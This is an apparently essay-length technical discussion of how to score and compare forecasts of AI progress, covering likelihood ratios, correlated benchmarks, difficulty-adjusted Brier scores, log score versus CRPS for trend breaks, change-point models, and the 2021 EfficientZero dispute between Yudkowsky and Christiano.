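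### How many forecasts are enough?

To plan a batch, the two sides need to know how much evidence each question should produce on average. Suppose one forecaster states the true probability, *q*, and the other says *p*. The first forecaster gains log₂(*q*/*p*) bits when the event happens and log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) when it doesn't, so the expected gain is

*q* log₂(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

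Statisticians call this quantity the relative entropy, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If A's 5% is the true rate, A gains 0.95 × 0.248 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.136 bits per forecast. If B's 20% is the true rate, B gains 0.20 × 2 − 0.80 × 0.248 = 0.20 bits. Odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 3.3 bits, so reaching them takes about 25 independent forecasts on average if A is right and about 17 if B is.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) connects the likelihood ratio to a betting rule that J. L. Kelly published in 1956. The rule gives the share of their money that gamblers should stake for it to grow as fast as possible in the long run. If A followed the rule at odds set by B, A's money would grow by exactly the likelihood ratio, so $100 would become $236 after five quiet outcomes. But A would be staking 75% of the money each time, so a single jump would leave only a quarter of it. The paper warns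 that the expected gain falls quickly for gamblers who overestimate their advantage, and notes that many gamblers stake only a fraction of what the rule recommends.

A batch large enough to reach 10 to 1 on average may still fall short. With 25 forecasts and a true rate of 5%, A has a 64% chance of getting at least that far ahead and a 13% chance of ending up behind B. With 50 forecasts, A is at least 10 to 1 ahead if there are four jumps or fewer, and B is if there are seven or more. Whichever of them is right has about a 90% chance of getting that far ahead.

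These figures assume that one of the two is exactly right. *Foresight Arena* derives a formula for the more usual question of whether one forecaster's average Brier score is really better than another's. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent forecasts must be about

6.2 × 4*q*(1 − *q*) × (gap between the forecasts)² / (advantage in Brier score)².

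If the questions are as uncertain as a coin toss and the forecaster typically differs from the market price by 15 percentage points, this formula gives about 350 forecasts to detect an advantage of 0.02. An advantage half that size needs four times as many, or about 1,400. Scores vary less on questions about rare events. A and B also differ by 15 points, so whichever is right has an expected advantage of 0.15² = 0.0225. They would need about 52 forecasts if the true rate is 5% and about 176 if it is 20%, because outcomes vary more when jumps are more common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar formula for comparing language models, which people writing a new test can use to work out how many questions to commission.

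For the milder disagreement that Christiano described, 4% against 12%, reaching 10 to 1 would take about 58 forecasts on average if he was right and about 42 if Yudkowsky was. Very rare events require even more forecasts. If A had said 0.5% and B 2%, the ratio between them would still be four, but A would need about 280 forecasts with few or no jumps instead of 25. When Yudkowsky had given no number for one possible event, Christiano told him that if he meant only 2%, they should probably talk about something less far out in the tails.

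People who keep a running score may also be tempted to stop when the forecaster they favor is ahead. An ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it assumes the number of forecasts was fixed in advance. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) construct intervals that remain valid whenever someone checks the score or stops, and test them on baseball and weather forecasts. Their method estimates how much better one forecaster has done on average, without assuming anything about how the outcomes were produced. The likelihood ratio offers similar protection. If A's probabilities are right, the chance that the ratio will ever reach 10 to 1 in B's favor is at most one in ten.

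### When one cause moves many outcomes

This arithmetic assumes that results are independent, but results on AI benchmarks (the standard tests of AI models) rarely are, because laboratories use the same chips, read the same papers and copy each other's methods. Suppose A and B make their usual forecasts for 50 benchmarks, and one new training method causes jumps on ten of them in the same year. Counting each benchmark separately gives B 10 × 2 − 40 × 0.248 = 10 bits, or odds of about 1,000 to 1. But if the ten jumps had a single cause, to which B gave 20% and A gave 5%, together they provide at most 2 bits of evidence for B, or odds of 4 to 1.

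Shared causes also weaken the evidence from years without jumps. If 50 benchmarks stay on trend because nobody found a new method, they don't count as 50 separate successes for A.

One remedy is to have forecasters give probabilities for the whole set of outcomes. Suppose B gives a 10% chance to a general advance that lifts all five benchmarks in a batch, and otherwise gives each benchmark an 11% chance of jumping by itself. B's overall probability for any one benchmark is still about 20%. Suppose A gives the general advance 2% and each separate jump 3%, for an overall probability of about 5%. With these joint probabilities, the batch gives very different evidence about the two forecasters.

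| Outcome | If all five are independent | With the joint forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No jumps | 2.4 to 1 for A | 1.7 to 1 for A |
| All five jump | 1,024 to 1 for B | 5 to 1 for B |

The forecasters can get the same result by forecasting in sequence. They give a probability for the first benchmark, see the result, and revise their probability for the second before its result comes in. If the first one jumps, B should raise the probability for the second from 20% to 56%, because a general advance now looks much more likely. A should raise it from 5% to 42%. The first jump favours B by 4 to 1, but the second adds a factor of only 1.3, and the other three hardly matter. This works only if the results arrive one at a time. If a laboratory announces all five on the same day, the two sides need to have written down their joint forecasts in advance.

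Election forecasters have the same problem, because a polling error in one state usually appears in others. *Scoring 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Predictions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, added up each forecaster's log scores across states. A commenter objected that this counts the shared part of the result many times, and was not surprised that *The Economist*, whose forecast had favoured Biden most strongly, came out best. The commenter proposed scoring the probability that each forecast gave to the exact combination of state results or, equivalently, scoring each state given the results of those already scored.

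Joint forecasts quickly become unmanageable, because fifty yes-or-no questions have more than a thousand trillion possible combinations of answers. A cruder method is to group the questions by likely cause and count each group once. The forecasting platform Metaculus does something like this in its contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* defines the head-to-head score as 100 times the natural logarithm of one side's probability divided by the other's, which is the likelihood ratio in different units. Metaculus then multiplies the scores of some related questions by weights between 0 and 1. If ten benchmarks share a cause and each gets a weight of 0.1, ten simultaneous jumps give B 2 bits in total, and ten quiet outcomes give A 0.25 bits. Somebody has to choose the weights before the results arrive, and people may reasonably disagree about which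 benchmarks belong together.

Adding more benchmarks eventually adds almost no information. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *r*, a batch of *n* outcomes carries about as much information about the average rate as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 50 benchmarks carry about as much information as 8.5 independent ones, and no number of benchmarks can carry more than 10 would, well short of the 17 to 25 that A and B need. To get more information, A and B would have to include other technologies or keep scoring for several years.

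*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) also recommends testing forecasters over several separate periods, partly because forecasters can benefit from gambling when many answers depend on one event. Its example is a forecaster in September 2024 answering many questions about American politics and economics in 2025. An honest forecaster estimates each answer under both possible election results and averages them. A forecaster who mainly wants to come first can pretend to know who will win. If 20 questions all depend on a 50–50 election, honest forecasts of 50% have a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Someone who assumes one result and gives 90% to every answer it implies will score 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. The average of 0.41 is much worse than 0.25, but the gambler beats every honest competitor half the time. The winner of a 2022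 forecasting contest admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the chance of each answer being correct. In a contest about AI progress, a competitor could gamble in the same way on whether a general advance will happen.

The more competitors there are, the more likely the leader was simply lucky. Metaculus guards against this by choosing its best AI systems on one set of questions and testing them against professional forecasters on another. *Metaculus Q4 AI Benchmarking* describes a contest in which 280 questions went only to the AI systems and another 122 went to both the AI systems and the professionals.

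*Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, by Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, says that all earlier mathematical work on forecasting competitions assumed independent events. One earlier mechanism could reliably pick a forecaster within ε of the best from a field of *n*, using a number of events proportional to log(*n*)/ε². By that formula, enlarging the field requires few extra events, but halving the acceptable error requires four times as many. The paper proves the first guarantees for correlated events, in a setting where an event can be strongly tied to others in the same block.

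### Who chooses the questions?

Christiano's offer to bet on anything Yudkowsky chose concedes little if both of them can study each question before giving a probability. If Yudkowsky picked a measure that looked ready to jump, Christiano could raise his 5%. The person who chooses gains mainly by knowing something the other does not. When they discussed how soon AI would solve hard mathematical problems, Christiano pointed out that the answer depended heavily on which problems the laboratories planned to attempt. He said he was trying to ignore whatever he knew about their plans, but that there was no particular reason to trust him to do so. Two forecasters worried about such an advantage could each propose a long list of questions and then draw the batch at random.

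Selection is a much bigger problem when forecasters can skip questions. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a forecaster's average Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast. *Scoring Rules and Automated Market Makers* describes how people whose reputation depends on their average Brier score have an incentive to answer only questions on which they expect to beat that average. A gradualist could earn an excellent average by forecasting that hundreds of mature technologies would not jump next year.

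The mix of questions also affects which skills count. Paleka and colleagues imagine a batch of 50 questions that are as uncertain as a coin toss and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts perfectly which rare events will happen but answers 50% on every coin toss, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another answers 5% on every rare event but cuts the average score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and gets about 0.10 overall. The second forecaster has a clearly better Brier score, although the first is much more useful to anyone interested in jumps. Under the log score, the two are nearly equal, because the first gains an average of 0.29 bits per rare event and the second gains about 0.31 bits per coin toss, if those forecasts are well calibrated. A batch meant to test views about jumps should consist mostly of questions about jumps.

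The choice of questions determines what a batch's result applies to. Paleka and colleagues examined a set of 6,402 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI forecasters with people, and found that 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. A forecaster could do well on that set without knowing much about technology. Questions that people write from news reports after the events have a different bias, because journalists rarely report that something unremarkable failed to happen.

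Recording errors also matter more for rare events. In one set of automatically generated questions, between 1% and 5% of the recorded answers were wrong. If a judge mistakenly records one jump in A and B's batch, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 4 × 1.19 ≈ 4.75, which would cancel A's gain from about nine quiet outcomes.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Comparing people on the same questions removes most of these problems, but sometimes the forecasters have no questions in common. This has happened with *ForecastBench* (2024), which began by comparing 17 language models using ordinary Brier scores. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs it, now asks 500 new questions every two weeks, half from prediction platforms and half generated from data series such as share prices. New models join every few months, but the human "superforecasters", people with exceptionally good forecasting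 records, took part only in July 2024.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain that FRI therefore switched to a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty.

For questions from prediction platforms, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. Suppose the market gives a jump a 10% chance and there is no jump. The market scores 0.01, A scores 0.0025 and B scores 0.04 (lower is better). Subtracting the market's score gives A −0.0075 and B +0.03, before adding the average difficulty. If there is a jump, A gets +0.0925 and B gets −0.17. Because the adjusted score measures each person's performance relative to the market, it can be used to compare people who answered different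 questions.

The questions from data series have no market price. FRI treats each score on these questions as the sum of one number for the forecaster and one for the question, and estimates all the numbers together. If X beats Y by 0.05 on the questions they share, and Z beats Y by 0.02 on other questions, FRI estimates that X would beat Z by 0.03, even if X and Z never answered the same question.

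The method seems to work fairly well. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that when FRI tested it on simulated forecasters whose true ability was known, the ranking by adjusted scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. But Dominus also examined 423,396 forecasts and found that when the market's Brier score was one unit higher, the average forecaster's was only about two-thirds of a unit higher. Subtracting the whole unit therefore makes people who happened to get harder questions look better than they should. Correcting this would change the superforecasters' adjusted score by only 0.0006.

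A longer chain of comparisons is also less reliable. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the two were compared entirely through other models. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, makes the same complaint about AI systems in general in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. It adds that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary table in March 2026, but that three had fallen behind by April as more questions resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It warns that the comparison depends on an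 extrapolation that grows less reliable with time, and announces a new round of human forecasts for the autumn.

In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also began converting the average adjusted score into a "Brier Index", 100 × (1 − √score), on which 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns 50. Its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* says that the index is strictly proper because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* correctly disputes this. With a single question, the index depends only on the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so it would reward B for calling a jump impossible. The problem disappears as the number of questions grows.

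Index values from different dates are not comparable either. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their lead over the market's Brier score on those questions stayed at 0.0173. The index fell because FRI adds back the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, which rose from 0.056 to 0.077 as new ones resolved.

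For a dispute about jumps, the choice of baseline may matter more than these details. *Foresight Arena* also scores forecasters against the market price, so anyone who copies the price gets exactly zero. If the crowd already thinks a jump has a 5% chance, A earns nothing by agreeing, even if 5% is exactly right. The adjusted score would then show that B did worse than the crowd, but not whether A understands technology or can only read the price.

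## How should a forecast of a number allow for a jump?

Many technology forecasts are of a number, such as next year's best score on a benchmark or the price of a solar panel. A forecaster could give a probability for every possible value of the number. Reducing the forecast to a yes-or-no question about a jump would count growth just above the threshold for a jump the same as growth far beyond it.

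Suppose the logarithm of some measure has been rising by about 0.5 a year, which multiplies the measure by 1.65, and that the yearly rise usually differs from 0.5 by about 0.1. Forecaster A extends the trend and gives next year's log growth a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Forecaster B thinks A is probably right but that trends sometimes break, so B uses a mixture of two bell curves. B gives 95% of the probability to A's curve and the other 5% to a much wider one, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Log growth of 1.5 would multiply the measure by 4.5, which equals three years of growth at the usual rate.

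A judge who asks only for a range would see little difference between the two forecasts. The middle 90% of A's forecast runs from 0.34 to 0.66 and the middle 90% of B's from 0.34 to 0.77, so neither range includes the jump that B allows for.

### One jump under two scoring rules

For a number on a continuous scale, the log score uses the forecaster's probability density, the height of their curve at the value that occurred. The difference between two forecasters' scores is still the evidence in bits. If growth is exactly 0.5, A's density is 3.99 and B's is 3.80, so B loses log₂(3.99 / 3.80) = 0.07 bits by allowing for a jump. If growth is 1.5, which is ten of A's standard deviations above A's mean, B's density is 0.04 and A's is less than 10⁻²¹. B gains about 65 bits, and A would need around 900 on-trend years to make up the loss.

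The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives a very different picture. With lower scores better, its formula is

CRPS(*F*, *x*) = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − 1{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y*.

Here *x* is the outcome, *F*(*y*) is the forecaster's probability that the number will be at most *y*, and 1{*y* ≥ *x*} equals 1 if *y* is at least *x* and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold. For each *y*, the forecast gives a probability of yes to the question "will growth be at most *y*?" If growth turns out to be 1.5, the right answer is no for every threshold below 1.5. A was practically certain of yes for thresholds from about 0.8 up to 1.5, so A's penalty on each is almost 1, the maximum. B gave yes a probability between 95% and 97.5% at those thresholds, so B's penalties are only slightly lower, between 0.90 and 0.95.

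An equivalent formula is easier to calculate:

CRPS(*F*, *x*) = E|*X* − *x*| − ½ E|*X* − *X*′|,

where *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second gives some of that back to forecasters who admitted they were uncertain. After growth of 1.5, A scores 1.00 − 0.06 = 0.94 and B scores 0.97 − 0.10 = 0.87.

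| Log growth | B's lead over A on the log score | A's CRPS | B's CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.07 bits | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| 0.7 | −0.04 bits | 0.145 | 0.133 |
| 1.5 | +65 bits | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Under the log score, a single jump is enough to make a forecaster with thin tails lose the comparison. The jump has little effect under CRPS, because B also put most of the probability far from the outcome. B's CRPS advantage of 0.07 would disappear after about 22 on-trend years.

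Both rules are proper, but that only guarantees that the true distribution gets the best score on average. They can rank two imperfect forecasts differently, both on average and in a single year. When growth is 0.7, for example, A gets the better log score because its density is slightly higher there, while B gets the better CRPS because its tail pulls the whole forecast a little closer to the outcome.

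### Which rule suits which purpose?

CRPS suits people whose losses are roughly proportional to the size of the miss, such as a company deciding how much capacity to build. It is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. If the forecast is a single number, CRPS equals the absolute error, so a judge can compare B's mixture with a trend line that has no probabilities attached.

The log score is suited to judging which of two views the evidence supports, because it depends only on the probability of the outcome under each view. Statisticians have long disagreed about whether a score should depend on anything else. Gneiting and Raftery quote José Bernardo's view that only the probability near the true value should count, and report that atmospheric scientists preferred rules that give credit for coming close.

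Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, sides with Bernardo. One of Du's objections to CRPS is that it gives its best score to an outcome at the median of the forecast, even if the forecaster thought that outcome practically impossible. This could easily happen with forecasts of jumps. Suppose a forecaster thinks growth will either stay on trend at 0.5 or triple to 1.5, and divides the probability equally between narrow bell curves centered on those values, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If growth is 1.0, both predictions were wrong, but the CRPS is 0.22. If growth is 0.5, at the center of one of the curves, the CRPS is 0.26, which is worse.

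Du also shows that changing the scale can change which forecast has the better CRPS. In one example, one forecast of wind speed scores better, but the other scores better when both are converted to wind power, which depends on the cube of the speed. The difference between their log scores stays the same. If A and B had forecast the growth factor instead of its logarithm, their CRPS after the jump would have been 2.73 and 2.53, while B's lead on the log score would still have been 65 bits. This is another reason to fix the scale in advance.

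The log score has a weakness when the outcome can take only certain values. A test with 100 equally weighted questions, for example, can only produce whole percentages. A forecaster who draws an extremely narrow spike at each whole number can make the density there, and so their score, as high as they like without knowing anything about AI. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a forecasting challenge in 2005. It disappears if forecasters give a probability for each possible test result instead of a density.

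### Repairs, and what they cost in honesty

Sixty-five bits is far more evidence than any one year should provide. The figure is so large because A's bell curve gives growth of 1.5 or more a probability below 10⁻²³, which is far lower than almost anyone means by calling a jump unlikely.

The best fix is for A to make a more realistic forecast, because A's standard deviation of 0.1 is only an estimate. If A estimated the mean and standard deviation from five past changes, the appropriate forecast is a Student's t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which looks like a bell curve with much fatter tails. Farmer and Lafond found the same effect in their work on technology costs. With that forecast, A would trail B by about 5 bits after the jump instead of 65. In an on-trend year, A would score 0.22 bits worse than with the original bell curve.

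Widening the bell curve is a worse solution than using a mixture, which can fit both typical years and jumps. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019) warns that the log score's sensitivity to outliers can lead people to choose models with larger variances, even where these are not the best for most of the data. Suppose nineteen years have typical growth and one has growth of 1.5. The bell curve with the best log score over those twenty years has a standard deviation of about 0.24, more than twice the best value for the nineteen typical years alone.

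The judge can also simply score ranges instead of exact values. If the top range is "growth above 1.0", A gives it a probability of about 0.00003% and B gives it 4.2%, so B scores 17 bits better than A if a jump lands in that range. This is still a proper scoring rule for the probabilities of the ranges, but it treats growth of 1.1 and growth of 5 as the same result.

The judge can also require a minimum tail probability. If everybody must put at least 1% on the wide curve, B's lead after the jump falls to about log₂ (0.05 / 0.01) = 2.3 bits. However, the record then no longer shows whether someone believes 1% or 0.01%, and that difference may be what the dispute is about. If the judge adds the 1% after receiving the forecasts, the addition also affects people who believe more than the minimum. B would do best to report about 4% for the wide curve, so that the judge's addition raises it to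 5%.

Of the options, capping the penalty gives forecasters the least reason to report what they believe. If nobody can lose more than 6 bits on a yes-or-no question about a jump, a forecaster who believes the chance is 2% expects to lose 0.14 bits by reporting 2%, but only 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 bits by reporting zero. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 4.2% should report zero, so forecasters with quite different views would give the same forecast. A cap of 10 bits does less damage, because only people who believe the chance is below about 0.27% would do better by reporting zero.

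CRPS avoids these huge penalties, but it is a poor check on the tails. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) cites a proof that CRPS cannot distinguish between forecasts with different tail behaviour, and a later proof that extends the result to all proper scoring rules. A forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible. In the example, if A is right, B's unnecessary tail worsens its CRPS by an average of only 0.0017 a year, compared with A's average score of 0.056. Weighted scoring rules, which give some outcomes more importance than others, are meant to fix this but have other problems.

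### Scoring the claim that everyone will predict badly

Supporters of the jump view sometimes say that nobody can forecast progress in AI well. This claim is hard to test until they express it as a probability distribution, which should be wider than other people's and can score worse than narrower ones.

Forecaster C agrees with A that growth will probably be around 0.5, but uses a standard deviation of 0.3. In a year exactly on trend, C's density is a third of A's, so C scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits lower than A. C scores higher than A if growth differs from 0.5 by more than 0.16. On average, C will score 0.94 bits a year lower than A if A's distribution is right, and 4.2 bits a year higher if C's is. Reaching odds of 10 to 1 in favor of the right distribution would take about four years on average if it is A's, and only about one if it is C's.

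Under C, every year is hard to predict, whereas under B most years are easy to predict and a few are nearly impossible. C's penalty in an on-trend year is about 22 times B's, and after growth of 1.5, C is still 3 bits behind B. Someone who expects rare jumps should therefore choose the mixture rather than a vague forecast.

The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a forecast that is too wide beats one that is too narrow. In another of Du's examples, the outcomes come from a bell curve, and two forecasters both have the right mean. One overstates the standard deviation by some factor, and the other understates it by the same factor. If the factor is two and the true standard deviation is 1, the wide forecast does better on the log score by 0.7 bits on average, but the narrow one has the better (lower) average CRPS, 0.61 against 0.66. Du warns that this is not a general rule about wide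 and narrow forecasts. Still, a judge who chose the rule after seeing these forecasts could decide whether the underconfident or the overconfident forecaster won.

We can also test the word "everyone". Suppose ten experts each publish a range for a different quantity and give it an 80% chance of containing the outcome. If they are right about their own accuracy, and the quantities have little to do with one another, about two ranges should miss. Without forecasting any of the quantities, a sceptic might say that each range has a 50% chance of missing. If six miss, the sceptic scores 5.2 bits more than the experts. If only two miss, the experts score 2.8 bits more than the sceptic.

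### Can a model see a break coming?

So far B has asserted the 5% chance of a break, but it would be better to estimate it from the data. Statisticians have many methods for finding breaks, which they call change-points. *Predicting Future Change-points in Time Series* (2024) observes that nearly all of these methods detect breaks that have already happened, and that predicting the next one remains largely unexplored. The paper proposes a model in which a hidden quantity drifts until it reaches a threshold and causes a break, so a forecaster can estimate when the next break will come.

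*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 benchmarks and 179 AI models into a single scale of ability. A straight line fitted to the best models up to the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. When Ho and colleagues later fitted a line with one break to the full data, the break fell in April 2024, and progress was 1.95 times as fast after it. The September forecast missed some of this change even though its data extended five months past the break.

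Ho and colleagues also tested how quickly their method detects a break. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Even if the method never missed a real break, an alarm would therefore provide at most log₂ (1 / 0.38) = 1.4 bits of evidence for one.

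Analysts disagree about when the 2024 break occurred. The research group METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the acceleration on this measure in October 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts it in February or March, and points out that several models without built-in reasoning are already on the faster trend. If the earlier date is right, the arrival of reasoning models was the wrong sign to watch for.

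Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve by fitting each to early data and checking its predictions against later data. On three of four measures of ability, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. On the fourth, a single straight line did best. A line that could bend once, at a date chosen automatically from the data, did not do best overall. The two-line method had an advantage because the analysts specified which models were reasoning models, and nobody could have drawn the second line before such models existed.

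A break can also be a slowdown. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed, in June 2025. Such a curve is at half its maximum height at its steepest point, so the fit implied that AI models would never handle tasks more than twice as long as the length the curve gave for June 2025. Events could easily contradict this forecast. Two months later, Epoch AI found strong evidence that the same measure had been speeding up, even on a logarithmic scale, which fits poorly with a curve that started to flatten in mid-2025. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, rather than to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

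Their theoretical argument is more useful for thinking about jumps. They suppose that total ability is the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-curve. As one levels off, another takes over, and the total keeps growing rapidly until the last one has passed its steepest point. If so, someone who extends the trend is implicitly predicting that new breakthroughs will keep arriving on time.

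The most flexible curves with breaks come from research on how AI systems improve with scale. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, use the formula

*y* = *a* + *b* *x*^(−*c*₀) × ∏ᵢ (1 + (*x*/*d*ᵢ)^(1/*f*ᵢ))^(−*c*ᵢ*f*ᵢ),

where *x* is something that researchers increase, such as the amount of training data, and *y* is a measure of performance, such as the error rate. If there are no breaks and *a* is zero, the curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each break *i* adds a factor to the product: *d*ᵢ is where the break happens, *c*ᵢ is how much the slope changes, and a small *f*ᵢ makes the change sharp. In a comparison of five formulas, this one gave the best extrapolations on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks.

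In most of these successes, the data already reached the region around the break. Caballero and colleagues also trained small models to add four-digit numbers, and the curve turned sharply downwards at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate it accurately only if they included models trained on at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed data up to 415 examples.

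In the formula, a sharp break with *f* = 0.1 and *c* = 1 contributes a factor of (1 + 0.5¹⁰)^(−0.1) at half the scale where the break happens, which differs from 1 by only 0.01%. Any realistic amount of noise would hide that difference, so the earlier data contain practically no information about the break. If the break is gradual, with *f* = 1, the factor at the same point is already 0.67, and a forecaster has a good chance of noticing the break.

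Researchers also have to choose the number of breaks. Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the data from the largest scales and picking the number that best predicts them, but this method can only count breaks that have left some trace in the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) offers a Bayesian alternative to the single best-fitting curve that most methods produce. This is closer to what B needs, but the chance of a sharp break beyond the data must still come mainly from the forecaster's starting assumptions.

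B therefore has to estimate the 5% from the histories of other technologies. AI Impacts' rate for hundred-year jumps, about 0.1% a year, is probably much too low for this purpose, because growth of 1.5 on B's measure would be only two years ahead of the trend.

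## How much credit is due for an event that seemed unremarkable beforehand?

Forecasters A and B wrote down their probabilities, so a judge can score them. Most people who argue about technology leave no such record. When something happens, they say that it did not surprise them or that it was consistent with their model, and they feel they deserve some credit.

Credit depends on the likelihood ratio, so a forecaster can earn it for an unremarkable event, as A earned a quarter of a bit for a quiet year, but only if the rival thought the event less likely. A forecaster who says "It did not surprise me" could have given the event 30% or 95%, and the rival may not have been surprised either. "My model permits it" means only that the probability was above zero. If a model gives twenty outcomes equal probability, each gets 5%, and a rival who gave 50% to the outcome that occurred scores 3.3 bits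 more.

When people told Yudkowsky that the AI catastrophe he feared definitely could not begin in 2022, he answered that a start in 2022 would not surprise him. He considered this an admission of ignorance rather than a bold forecast. He and the others may still have disagreed, but nobody can score the disagreement without numbers. If he meant 2% and the other person meant 0.1%, he would have finished 4.3 bits ahead of that person had the catastrophe begun, and he finished 0.03 bits behind when it didn't.

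### EfficientZero

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which learns each Atari game from about two hours of practice. On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that the new paper's results, if true, were "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI.

The benchmark consists of 26 games, and a program may make 100,000 moves in each while it learns, which is about two hours of play. Random play scores 0%, and a human with two hours of practice scores 100%. EfficientZero averaged 194%, with a median of 109%, and beat the human at 14 of the games. The previous best program, SPR, averaged 70%, with a median of 42%. A few games have a large effect on the average. EfficientZero scored about 1,430% on Breakout, which alone contributes 55 of the 194 points.

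Ye and colleagues built EfficientZero from MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible futures. MuZero's model learns only from sparse signals such as rewards. EfficientZero also compares the situation it predicted with the one that follows, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. It predicts the total reward over the next few moves rather than the exact moment of each point, and it corrects for older practice games that were played by a weaker version of itself. Without the comparison step, its average score falls from 194% to 88%.

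The size of the improvement depends on what one compares.

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| EfficientZero's average score to SPR's | 2.8 |
| EfficientZero's median score to SPR's | 2.6 |
| Practice MuZero would need to match EfficientZero (Gwern's estimate) | 3.8 |
| Practice an older program, DQN, used to reach similar scores | 500 |
| MuZero's practice to EfficientZero's, in Yudkowsky's first message | 2,000 |

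Yudkowsky's first message compared EfficientZero's 100,000 moves with MuZero's 200 million frames of video. That ratio exaggerates the gain because each move lasts four frames and because, as he noted, MuZero had reached a higher level. He also distrusted the ratios of scores and wanted to know how much more practice the previous best program would have needed to match EfficientZero. He wrote to the paper's first author, who replied that the team had not measured this because the runs would cost too much.

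The blogger Gwern Branwen roughly estimated from a graph that MuZero would need 3.8 times as much practice as EfficientZero to reach the same score. After the same amount of practice, EfficientZero had reached 190% and MuZero about 50%, and the estimate assumes that MuZero would keep improving in a straight line (190 / 50 = 3.8). The true figure could be much higher if MuZero's learning levelled off. But MuZero did not hold the record, and the same calculation for SPR gives only 2.8.

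Nine months earlier, *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) had already estimated a trend for this measure by comparing how much practice different programs needed to reach the same score. On Atari games, efficiency had doubled every 10 to 18 months. At that rate, it should grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3 in one year and 2.5 to 5.3 in two, so a fourfold gain is within the expected range for two years but above it for one. Dorner commented that EfficientZero was somewhat better than expected for that year, but not extremely far off the trend.

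Yudkowsky thought the result mattered because it concerned the kind of AI he considered closest to general intelligence, and because DeepMind had worked hard on its own program. Christiano doubted that DeepMind had tried very hard at learning from so little practice. MuZero had never held this record, and SPR came from a much smaller academic group. He argued that simply combining the two would have beaten the record by a good margin. He guessed that the field had improved fourfold in one year, twofold in the next and now fourfold again, which he did not find mind-blowing.

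His 10% estimate depended on how much effort DeepMind had already put into the problem. If DeepMind had put in as much as the new team and failed, he would have given a new project of that size a 10–20% chance of big progress. Without that effort from DeepMind, he thought the chance was higher.

On 5 November Holden Karnofsky asked why the argument had continued after the estimated gain fell to fourfold. Yudkowsky explained that he had first thought the gain was tenfold or a hundredfold, and agreed that fourfold over two years was ordinary for software and did not challenge Christiano's view. By then DeepMind had published *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), which tested similar additions to MuZero on harder games. A friend at DeepMind told Beth Barnes, another participant, that the lab had tried the idea earlier, when it was not concerned with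 reducing the amount of practice needed, and found that it didn't help.

EfficientZero seems to have been a lasting advance. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still lists its successor, EfficientZero V2, as the record holder on the benchmark.

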